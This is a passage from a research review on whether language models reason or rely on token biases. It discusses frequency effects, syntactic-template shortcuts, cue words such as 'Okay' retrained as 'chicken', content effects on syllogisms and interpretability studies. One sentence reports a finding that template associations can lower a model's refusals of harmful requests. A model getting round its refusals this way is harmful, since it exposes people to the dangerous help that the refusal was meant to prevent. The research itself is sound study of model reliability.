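Real questions differ in many ways at once, so Watson and colleagues used propensity scores. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a question would have it, given its dataset, format and other features. They could then compare, for example, vague questions with questions that were about as likely to be vague but weren't. These comparisons supported vagueness and complex clauses as risk factors. The method didn't work for answerability or clear purpose, because the questions with and without those features had too little in common, so Watson and colleagues treat those two as correlations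 only.

Matching can adjust only for what the researchers measured, and they had no direct rating of each question's difficulty. Two questions from the same dataset can have the same linguistic features but require very different amounts of knowledge. The result for vagueness is therefore stronger evidence than a raw correlation but weaker evidence than an experiment.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 counted the items in a list more accurately when the right answer was a common number. But common numbers are often small, and short lists are easier to count. To separate the effect of frequency from that of list length, the researchers picked numbers at least twice as frequent as a close neighbour and compared accuracy on each number n with accuracy on the less frequent numbers among n − 2, n − 1, n + 1 and n + 2. The lists in the two groups were about equally long on average, and the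 models still did much better on the common numbers.

Perturbation goes further by changing the feature within the same question, as the matched-pair experiments do. This isolates the effect of a single word fairly well. A researcher who suspects that "never" causes errors can replace it with "at no time" and see whether the errors disappear. The effect of vagueness is harder to isolate, because making a question more specific adds information as well as clarifying the wording. If accuracy rises, the original wording may have misled the model, or the question may not have contained enough information to identify the answer.

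Wrong answers to existing questions can also provide evidence because a misleading cue, unlike difficulty alone, predicts a particular mistake. On benchmarks with three or more options, researchers could check whether a model that gets a question wrong tends to choose the same wrong option as the word-count classifier. *Embers of Autoregression* includes a version of this test. When the researchers replaced one word in each sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, such as "own" with "owl", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the expected sentence more often than the correct one, which is hard to attribute to difficulty alone.

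The confound doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, because a reliable sign of failure is useful whatever its cause. It does matter when the aim is to prevent errors by rewriting questions, because removing a negation won't help if the question was hard for another reason. Watson and colleagues hope their results will lead to this kind of rewriting.

### Signals in the reasoning text

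The text a model writes can predict its errors better than the text of the question. In experiments by Moran and Whiting, adding features of the model's written reasoning about whether it could answer, such as counts of "maybe", "wait" and "stuck", improved prediction in six of seven cases. The AUROC rose from 0.502 to 0.683 for GPT-4o on factual questions, and from 0.662 to 0.788 for Gemini Flash on legal ones. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B on scientific coding problems, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.54, but features of the model's attempted solution raised it to 0.858. Predictors that use the model's text have an advantage over question-only ones because an attempted solution may already contain the mistake or be visibly unfinished. The reasoning about whether it can answer may also include an attempt, since reasoning models often tried to solve a mathematics problem when asked only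 whether they could.

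## How training data creates the associations

If a word in a question pushes a model towards a wrong answer, the model presumably learned the link from its training text. Checking this requires that text, which most developers of the best-known models keep private, so researchers have worked mainly with small open models with published training data. The earliest evidence is a correlation between how often a number appears in the data and how well a model does arithmetic with it. Later experiments changed the training and measured the effect.

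### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They then tested three models trained on it, the largest of which was GPT-J-6B, with six billion parameters. The models usually saw a few solved examples before a question such as "What is 23 times 18?" For each first number, the researchers averaged accuracy over second numbers from 1 to 50. The averages for 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points, although neither number is obviously harder to multiply.

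To summarise the pattern over all the numbers, they defined

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For the first number in a multiplication, this compares about ten common numbers with about ten rarer ones. "Rare" is relative, since even the rarer ones appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times. These are some of GPT-J's results, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points:

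| Task | Solved examples | Average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 |

In the last two rows, the question was "What is 23 # 18?", and the model had to work out from the examples what "#" meant.

A gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right when the first number was common and at most 22.4% when it was rare. The gap rose to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number appears within five words of the right answer. That would fit a model recalling multiplication facts from its training text.

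But Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they warn that other differences between the numbers could explain some of the effect. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. This problem remains for the overall gap, but comparing 23 with 24 largely avoids it, as does comparing neighbouring numbers, which *Embers of Autoregression* did for counting.

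The researchers also found that the gap usually grew as they added solved examples, and took this as a further sign that the model relied on patterns in its training data. Some of that growth occurs because low average accuracy limits the size of the gap. When average accuracy is 3.1%, a model whose every success involved the most common tenth of the numbers would score 31% on them, so the gap can't exceed 31 percentage points. Between the last two rows of the table, the gap fell from 4.5 to 3.6 times average accuracy.

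After eight solved examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and showed no gap between frequent and rare numbers. The task only requires appending a zero, so the model may have learned a rule that works for any number. A score that high also leaves almost no room for a gap.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) went beyond correlation by creating an association themselves. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, training them further on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own syntactic template. A statement about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording was deliberately vague so that no word like "located"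 would reveal the kind of fact.

They then tested five versions of each prompt. The examples below use a simpler question than the experiment did. The scores are the share of prompts that the instruction-following 7B model completed with the expected name. One column is for the template paired with that kind of fact in training, and the other is for a template from another subject area.

| Version | Example | Own template | Another area's template |
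|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the template. The synonym version keeps both, and the antonym and disfluent versions keep only the template.

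A score of 0.90 on the antonym prompts is a bad sign. "Where is Paris undefined?" has no sensible answer, so a model that used the meaning of the words should not treat it like "Where is Paris located?". The 7B model scored almost the same on both kinds of prompt, and so did the 13B model, at 0.93 and 0.94. Scores dropped when the prompts used another area's template, which suggests that the models relied on an association between the template and its subject area. The 13B model was no less affected, falling from 0.94 to 0.40 on the exact wording.

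The antonym test has a flaw, however. In the paper's antonym example for countries, a place "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. "Lack" and "detachment" cancel out, so the sentence still expresses a connection. Another antonym in the paper, in which one thing "rarely connects to" the other, does reverse the meaning. The score of 0.90 would be easier to interpret if it covered only prompts like that one.

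The disfluent prompts follow the same sequence of parts of speech, yet the model completed only 22% of them correctly, so the template alone wasn't enough. The short words may have mattered. In the printed country example, the synonym and antonym versions keep "is", "to" and "a" in their original places, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". A model that had learned to recognise these short words in their usual positions would produce the same scores as one that had learned the grammatical pattern. Changing the short words while keeping the sentence fluent would show which of the two the model had learned.

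It's also debatable whether the models were making mistakes. The wording was so vague that the template was often the best clue to the intended fact. "Paris evidently shares an established relationship with" could end with France, the Seine or the Louvre. In training, one template had always led to a country and another to a genre, so it made sense to treat the template as part of the question. When Catalonia appeared in a template written for facts about what type of thing something is, the 7B model answered "province", while the answer key had "Spain". The experiment is good evidence that a model will learn to use a template when it is informative, but weaker evidence that the template would override words that made the question clear.

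### Whether the models had memorised the pairs

Stored word pairs alone don't explain these results. If the model had only learned to produce "France" whenever it saw "Paris", it could answer correctly even when a question's meaning had been destroyed, without any role for syntax. But it would then do equally well with any template, and the 7B model fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the template changed. It also scored just 0.22 on disfluent prompts with the right template, although those contain the same names.

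Memorised pairs could still account for many of the answers that stayed correct when the template changed. OLMo 2 had been trained on trillions of tokens before the fine-tuning, and Paris and France must have appeared together many times in that data. Using invented places and countries would remove this earlier exposure, because the model could learn those pairs only from the fine-tuning statements.

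### Models that other people trained

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models, using questions and templates from FlanV2, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions. They knew that OLMo 2 had trained on the relevant parts of FlanV2, but could not confirm this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 4 Maverick. They therefore describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative.

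Since they couldn't see which templates the models had met with which questions, they inferred it from the models' answers. If a model answered a question correctly with a certain template, they treated that template as familiar for the question, and otherwise as unfamiliar. They then replaced words with synonyms and tested again. These are the accuracies on two of the tasks, judging the sentiment of short posts and natural language inference:

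| Model | Sentiment, familiar | Sentiment, unfamiliar | Inference, familiar | Inference, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

OLMo 2 and the two OpenAI models also did worse with unfamiliar templates on two further tasks, one of them summarising news articles.

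The way the researchers sorted the templates could produce these gaps by itself. Suppose one template is confusing. A model gets a question wrong with it, so the template counts as unfamiliar for that question. Replacing a word with a synonym probably leaves the template just as confusing, and the model gets the question wrong again. Any model sensitive to wording would show a gap on this test, whether or not its training had tied the template to a subject. Researchers could avoid this problem for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by counting how often each template appears with each task in that data.

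Some of the samples may also have been very small. GPT-4o's sentiment scores are all multiples of one sixteenth with familiar templates and one fourteenth with unfamiliar ones. If the model got 11 of 16 and 5 of 14 right, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14, Fisher's exact test).

The paper takes Llama 4 Maverick's nearly constant scores on inference as a sign of memorisation, but they could equally come from a model that does the task about as well with any template. The individual answers are easier to interpret. When asked how the attitude of a cheerful post about a film would "not be labeled", GPT-4o-mini ignored the "not" and answered the usual question, saying the post would likely be labelled positive.

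Shaib and colleagues report in a safety case study that these associations can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They did not test any reasoning models.

### The first words of a response

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied cues in the model's own response, whereas the experiments above changed the prompt. Such a cue isn't a token bias as defined at the start, but it can form in the same way, and the researchers traced it to particular training text.

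The researchers worked mostly with the base version of Olmo-3-7B, a later model in the OLMo series. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it got 42% right. The researchers then wrote the first two tokens of each response and let the model continue. The first token was a full stop followed by a blank line (the prompt ended without a full stop), and the second was "Okay". Accuracy rose to 78%, slightly above the 75% achieved by a version trained with reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

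In one problem, the model had to find the total number of students in a school where 834 students, or two-thirds of the school, take music. When the model opened its response with "Answer", it wrote 1,002 and stopped. When the model opened with "Okay", it restated the problem, worked through it and reached the correct total of 1,251.

A simple identity separates the effect of the opening from everything after it. If x is the prompt, c the opening and y the rest of the response, then

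P(c and y, given x) = P(c, given x) × P(y, given x and c)

Writing the opening for the model sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The model could therefore already do everything it did after "Okay", but it produced that opening only some of the time. Repeated attempts support this, since the model solved 94% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue and 95% with it.

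Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by changing the first factor. In the researchers' own training run, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. They then let one model start a response and the other finish it:

| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | After reinforcement learning | 43.7% |
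| After reinforcement learning | Base | 77.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | 75.1% |

Almost the whole gain followed the opening, which here ran to two tokens past the first blank line.

The full stop and blank line alone gave 76.6% accuracy, because the model nearly always continued with "Okay" anyway. Before any change to the training data, an arbitrary word didn't work. With five randomly chosen tokens after the blank line, accuracy ranged from 33% to 47%. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was around 70%, but from the third paragraph on it was below the 38% that the model managed with no insertion.

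The cue increased the average response length from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but this doesn't fully explain the gain either. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, the ones with the cue were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Olmo's developers included worked solutions generated by other models in its mid-training data, a smaller and more selective collection used late in a base model's training. "Okay" was the first word of 83% of these solutions. To test whether this was why "Okay" had become a cue, Wang and colleagues started from the model as it was before mid-training and repeated that stage with edited text.

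They trained three versions, each on 10 billion tokens. One used the original text. For another, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". The third used the text with "chicken" and made one more change, replacing the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers with "Okay,". The starting point, the order of the documents and the random seed were the same each time. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent, with no supplied opening and with each word after the full stop and blank line:

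| Mid-training text | No opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Same, with "Okay," labelling questions | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

With the original text, the model did very badly when its response started with "Chicken". Asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. After the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used "chicken" to mean a bird or food in other contexts.

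The 2.4% and 37.2% accuracies come from two separately trained models, so some of the difference could come from the training runs and not from the cue. Accuracy with no opening also rose by 9.5 points, which replacing one word doesn't obviously explain. But accuracy with "Chicken" rose by 34.8 points, and the effect reappeared with the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training. There, accuracy with "Chicken" was 18.2% with the original text and 76.9% with the edited text, about the same as with "Okay".

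The cue "Okay" still improved accuracy after the researchers removed the word from the mid-training text. The model had already learned something about the word, since the cue improved accuracy even before mid-training. After the removal, however, the probability of "Okay" following the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, so the model would almost never write the word itself.

The third version removed the effect by giving "Okay" a new role. When a response began with "Okay", the model no longer tried to factor the expression. Instead, it wrote and answered a different question, about the first step in solving 2x + 3 = 5x − 4. This fits the new training text, in which "Okay," came before short questions.

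A second model, SmolLM3-3B, showed the same pattern with far fewer edits. Reasoning solutions made up only 0.55% of its training tokens, and the researchers changed "Okay" to "Chicken" in 1,495 places across about 1.7 million documents. Accuracy after "Chicken" rose from 1.1% to 11.7%. When the researchers made "Okay," a label for questions, accuracy after "Okay" fell from 19.0% to 1.8%. "Hmm" and "Alright" remained as useful as before, so the damage was specific to "Okay" and not a general loss of mathematical ability.

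### A cue in the prompt

Wang and colleagues made a similar change to an instruction. "Think step by step" seems to help because it describes a sensible procedure. To find out whether a phrase without that meaning could do the same job, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training text. They then put one phrase or the other in the prompt and let the model write the whole response:

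| Instruction in the prompt | Original training text | Edited training text |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 12% | 15% |
| Think duck duck goose | 6% | 17% |

In the edited model, the nonsensical instruction worked about as well as the sensible one. This result is closer to a token bias, because the researchers changed the prompt and could predict the direction of the effect from the training data.

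The result is much less dramatic than the one for "Chicken". Accuracy was low throughout, and accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose by 3 points, so perhaps 8 of the 11 points that "duck duck goose" gained came from the new association. "Think step by step" kept its effect, as "Okay" had, presumably because it appeared in the model's earlier training. The experiment shows that a phrase can acquire much the same effect as "step by step" without having its meaning, but it doesn't show that the meaning is irrelevant.

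### Depending on a token and being able to reason

A model can be doing real mathematics even when its success depends on the word "chicken". In these experiments, the word gave no information about the problem, such as how to factor an expression, so the working that followed had to come from the model. The model had the ability to do the mathematics, but it did badly without an arbitrary token to trigger that ability.

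The wording of a prompt can hide an ability in the same way, even after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model using a prompt that asked for the answer on a line after "Answer:". The model scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with that prompt, but 54.3% with one that asked for the answer in a box. Starting the response to the second prompt with a blank line and "Okay" raised the score to 92.4%.

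A model that fails after a change of wording doesn't necessarily have the ability to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested for the ability by supplying a cue, and the model then solved the problems. If no cue helps, the ability may be missing. They found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored no higher than 2% with any they tried in the same prompt format. With four worked examples, it scored 18.7%, and the openings they tested lowered that score.

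The main experiments also used small open base models, two of which had been trained on many solutions that began with the same word. The cue had almost no effect on versions of Olmo-3-7B that had received further training. It raised the assistant version's accuracy from 92.1% to 93.7% and left the reasoning version at about 96%, apparently because further training had already made good openings routine. It's therefore unclear how much the large commercial models of 2026 depend on such cues, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on them without their training data.

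### Changing the training to weaken an association

Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax in training data, especially within each subject area. If statements about countries and statements about genres used the same twenty patterns, the pattern would no longer indicate the subject. The idea is reasonable, but their fine-tuning experiment used only one template for each kind of fact, so it can't show how much variety is enough. Repeating the experiment with two, five and twenty shared templates would show this.

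Varied training data may also need to include examples that contradict the association. Removing "okay" from Olmo's mid-training text did not stop the word from working as a cue, but using it for something else did. Adding counterexamples also weakened the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied.

But contradictory examples can create a new problem. Once "Okay," had become a label for questions, starting a response with it gave far worse results than supplying no opening. The researchers intended this, to show that training could change what a cue predicts. Removing a word's influence on a model would require training examples that use the word in many different roles, so that it no longer predicts any one kind of text.

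Reinforcement learning instead makes the model more likely to produce an opening that works. This improves accuracy, but the model still depends on the opening. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still lost 35 points when the prompt changed. Training with several prompt formats might reduce this loss, but Wang and colleagues trained each model with only one.

They also suggest deliberately pairing useful behaviour with a cue during training so that the behaviour is easy to call up later. Such associations can also form by accident, because developers increasingly train on text written by other models, which tends to repeat the same openings and phrases. SmolLM3 needed fewer than 1,500 edits to learn a new cue, so a developer could easily overlook a repeated phrase that has the same effect.

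## What a bias shows about reasoning

The subtitle of the 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues is "Large Language Models Are Not Yet Genuine Reasoners". The step from a token bias to that verdict is an argument with two premises:

1. If a system is reasoning about a problem, changes to irrelevant wording don't shift its answers in a predictable direction.
2. Changes to irrelevant wording do shift this model's answers in a predictable direction.
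3. So this model is not reasoning about the problem.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject premise 1 or 2. The phrase "in a predictable direction" allows for random slips, which even a careful reasoner makes.

Jiang and colleagues support premise 1 with the principle of invariance, which they take from Tversky and Kahneman and apply under what they call a "broader interpretation". But the original principle is a standard for how a rational agent ought to choose between equivalent decision problems. An agent can fall short of such a standard and still be reasoning, just as someone can break a rule of grammar and still be speaking English.

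Their conclusion also varies in strength. They write that models "do not always apply reasoning consistently", which a few predictable failures would establish. They then write that models "primarily rely on token bias for response generation", which is a much stronger claim because it also covers the answers the models get right.

Premise 2 requires that the changed wording was irrelevant, and in many published tests it wasn't. The Bob example listed its options in a different order from the Linda example, and many of the rewritten arithmetic problems had larger numbers. The premise is better supported when GPT-4 decodes "owl" as "own", or when a model answers a riddle as if it still had a trick after the trick has been removed. Even then, the premise is supported only for the model and kind of prompt tested. GPT-4o's strong bias on the conjunction problems almost disappeared with a different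 style of prompt.

### People are influenced by content too

Jiang and colleagues open their paper with evidence that models reason better when a problem's content supports the right inference. They argue that valid reasoning would show no such correlation. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) reported this evidence in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, but drew almost the opposite lesson from it because people show the same correlation.

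The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), compares people with five models on three tasks. The models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models both did well, and believability had no significant effect on their accuracy.

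The second task was to judge whether syllogisms are valid. Here are two with the same form:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, but people are much more likely to accept the one about essays. In an earlier experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions 90% of the time. In the new experiment, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

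The third was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D but prefer the 3 to the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards read "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

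Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to choose exactly two cards, so a guess had a one in six chance of being right. Their human participants did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The larger models generally did better than the people. All five were more accurate with realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the version with arbitrary rules.

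As stated, premise 1 implies that a mathematician who solves the drinking problem but fails the card problem is not reasoning about the cards. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that abstract reasoning may be "a graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both people and models.

A defender of premise 1 could accept that people who approve a believable fallacy aren't reasoning at that moment. Dual-process theories of the mind say something like this, attributing such errors to a fast, intuitive system and correct answers to a slow, deliberate one. But the same person may reason well about the next problem, so the argument would then support a conclusion only about particular answers, not about whether a person or a model can reason.

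The human parallel covers only some of the biases found in models. The errors about students and drinkers come from beliefs about those groups, so they don't suggest that someone who can solve the horses puzzle would fail it with bunnies. People also did better than most models on riddles without a trick. Whether "people do it too" is a good defence therefore depends on human results for the particular bias.

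Similar accuracy can also have different causes. On the Wason task, people tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. The models made that mistake less often but more often chose a card such as F, which the rule doesn't apply to.

### Logic and plausibility in the same answer

A predictable shift shows that wording influences an answer, but logic may influence it as well. An experiment can measure both by varying them independently. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this with 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Some were valid and some invalid, and half of them had conclusions that are true in the real world. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, called an argument valid when it answered without a chain of thought. The percentages are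 calculated from the paper's accuracy figures:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 32.5% | 2.0% |

A true conclusion raised the model's rate of "valid" answers by 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 points for invalid ones. The average, 34.8 points, is the paper's measure of the content effect (written as 0.348). In the same table, validity raised the rate of "valid" answers by 67.5 points when the conclusion was true and 59.0 points when it was false, an average of 63.2.

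So logic influenced the model almost twice as much as plausibility did. If the model had judged only by plausibility, the content effect would have been 1, and validity would have made no difference. Premise 2 is true of this model, but it would be odd to say the model ignored logic.

In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 judged syllogisms mostly by whether their content was plausible, rather than by whether the argument was valid. A content effect can therefore mean that plausibility distorts a model's logical judgement or that it replaces that judgement. An experimenter needs to test all four combinations of validity and plausibility to tell which.

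Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the distortion inside the models. They subtracted average activations, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did for right and wrong answers, and found one direction that corresponds to judging an argument valid and another that corresponds to judging a statement true. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the cosine similarity for these two was between 0.48 and 0.64, compared with between −0.17 and 0.13 for two control concepts. The overlap was more than a correlation, because pushing the activations along the truth direction also changed the models' judgements of validity.

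They then tried to remove the influence of plausibility by adding a correction to the activations at one layer, based on the difference between the model's average activations when judging validity and when judging truth. The content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy went from 81.6% to 82.2%. If the model had based its answers entirely on plausibility, accuracy should have dropped towards chance. But accuracy hardly rose either. The model still got about 18% of the answers wrong with most of the bias removed, so the correction mostly spread the errors more evenly among the four groups.

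The researchers highlight the layer where the correction worked best, which makes the result look better than it is. They also report that Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose to 96.70%, but they give the same figure for that model with a chain of thought, so it could be a copying error.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of the network involved in syllogisms. They found mechanisms that work regardless of content but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. Bertolazzi and colleagues guess that this entanglement comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises and so true conclusions, but they didn't test that explanation.

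### Unreliable or unable

A model that solves a problem in one wording but fails it in another is unreliable, though it may still have the ability to solve the problem. The base models that did much better after the word "Okay" are an example.

An ability that appears only after the right word is of little use to someone who doesn't know the word. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the failure rate on ordinary wordings matters more than the best result on a chosen one. But to find out whether a model has an ability at all, an experimenter should try several wordings, as long as none of them gives away part of the solution. The experimenter could use "Okay", for example, but not an instruction to always choose the option with a single event.

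Passing a perturbation test doesn't prove that a model reasons. The model may have recognised a familiar puzzle despite the changes, relied on a cue that the changes didn't affect, or given every question the same answer.

Each additional kind of variation in the test problems rules out some of the shortcuts that could explain a model's correct answers. If a model still answers correctly when the names, numbers, order and story change, and changes its answer whenever the logic changes, any remaining shortcut must be sensitive to almost everything that matters to the problem. At some point, there is little reason to call it a shortcut. No finite test can show with certainty that this point has been reached, whether a model or a person takes it.

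### Looking inside the model

Two studies first posted in January 2026 looked for reasoning in the activations of language models and reached apparently opposite results. Both used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. A feature may respond to something a person can name, such as computer code.

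In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text, taking the 100 with the largest difference for each combination of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they then inserted a few words that strongly activated it into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. A feature that seemed to detect reasoning might instead be detecting words like "wait" or "let's".

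In the main experiments, 364 of 1,400 candidates passed that test, and the researchers examined 248 of those further. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro up to ten rounds to write text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and to paraphrase worked solutions so that the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which must respond to reasoning, not to words that merely accompany it, and must still respond when the reasoning is paraphrased.

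That definition is strict, because a feature that tracked reasoning in nearly all ordinary text would still fail if a persistent search found a few exceptions. The result also concerns only individual features. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, or a single feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

Their mathematical model shows why a search like this might find mostly cues even in a system that reasons. Suppose the activations during reasoning have two parts of equal overall strength. One is a cue that always lies in the same direction, with a strength of 1. The other varies with the problem and is spread over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. To keep most features inactive, the autoencoder reduces every component by, say, 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps 80% of its strength. The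 other part loses about 99% of its energy (the sum of its squared strengths), because almost all its components are too small to survive. The method can therefore miss the reasoning it is meant to detect, which weakens the negative result as evidence about the language model itself.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, searched differently. They compared activations after a prompt asking for a direct answer with those after a prompt asking for a chain of thought, at the point where the model begins its response. They picked out a feature and artificially raised its activation at that first step only, while still asking for a direct answer. These are some of the accuracies on GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic problems, in per cent:

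| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, feature raised | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

The models also wrote more when the feature was raised. Llama 3.1 8B's average output rose from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 234 for a full chain of thought. So the intervention seems to have made the model start working through the problem.

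The feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to several prompts that encourage reasoning, including "Think" and "Solve carefully". It responded less to a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without working anything out. That prompt activated it even less than a request for a direct answer did. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't just detect step-by-step phrasing.

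He and colleagues also suppressed the 25 features most closely linked to reasoning in Qwen3-4B while it wrote a chain of thought. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its responses were no shorter. Suppressing 25 unrelated but equally active features would help show whether the damage was specific to reasoning.

The two results can both be true because the researchers looked for different kinds of feature. Ma and colleagues wanted one that is active whenever a text contains reasoning. He and colleagues found one that helps to start the reasoning and fades soon afterwards. They call it a "reasoning-mode signal", and stronger activation didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Ma and colleagues might have missed a feature that peaks as a response begins, since they drew their candidates from passages of existing text. He and colleagues tried only a handful of wordings, so a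 search as persistent as the one with Gemini might well find text that activates their feature without any reasoning.

Differences between models are unlikely to be the main explanation, since both studies included Gemma 3 4B and 12B.

Neither study settles whether the argument from invariance is right. A model may reason even if researchers find no single reasoning feature, and a feature that starts a chain of thought may start one with unsound steps. Researchers also need a definition of reasoning before they know what to look for, and premise 1 was supposed to supply it.

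### High scores and biased answers

The claim that language models rely primarily on token bias is hard to defend as a general statement about the models of 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. A familiar phrase might suggest a method for solving an open problem, but it can't supply the whole proof, and the model can't recall a proof that nobody has written.

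Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. By that definition, a model that produces a correct new proof has reasoned at least once, even if its answers to other problems change with the wording. The definition concerns how a model reached one answer, while premise 1 concerns how its answers compare across wordings, so a model can easily satisfy one and not the other.

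A model can also have a strong bias and still score high on a benchmark. Suppose a familiar cue points to the right answer in 98% of the questions and to a wrong one in the rest. A model that follows the cue whenever it conflicts with logic could score 98%, but it would score zero on a test made up only of such conflicts.

FrontierMath probably contains few easy cues, so its scores are much better evidence of ability than that example might suggest. But they only measure performance on each problem as written. An evaluator would need to test a reworded version of each problem to know whether the wording mattered.

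Results on one kind of task may not carry over to another. On some planning problems in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Astra failed more than half of the pairs until the researchers specified the form of the answer. Its mathematics scores alone would have given a developer no reason to expect these failures.

The weaker conclusion of Jiang and colleagues, that models don't always reason consistently, still holds. It requires only that some changes in wording shift models' answers, and researchers have found such changes for models released in both 2024 and 2026.

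### What an evaluation should measure

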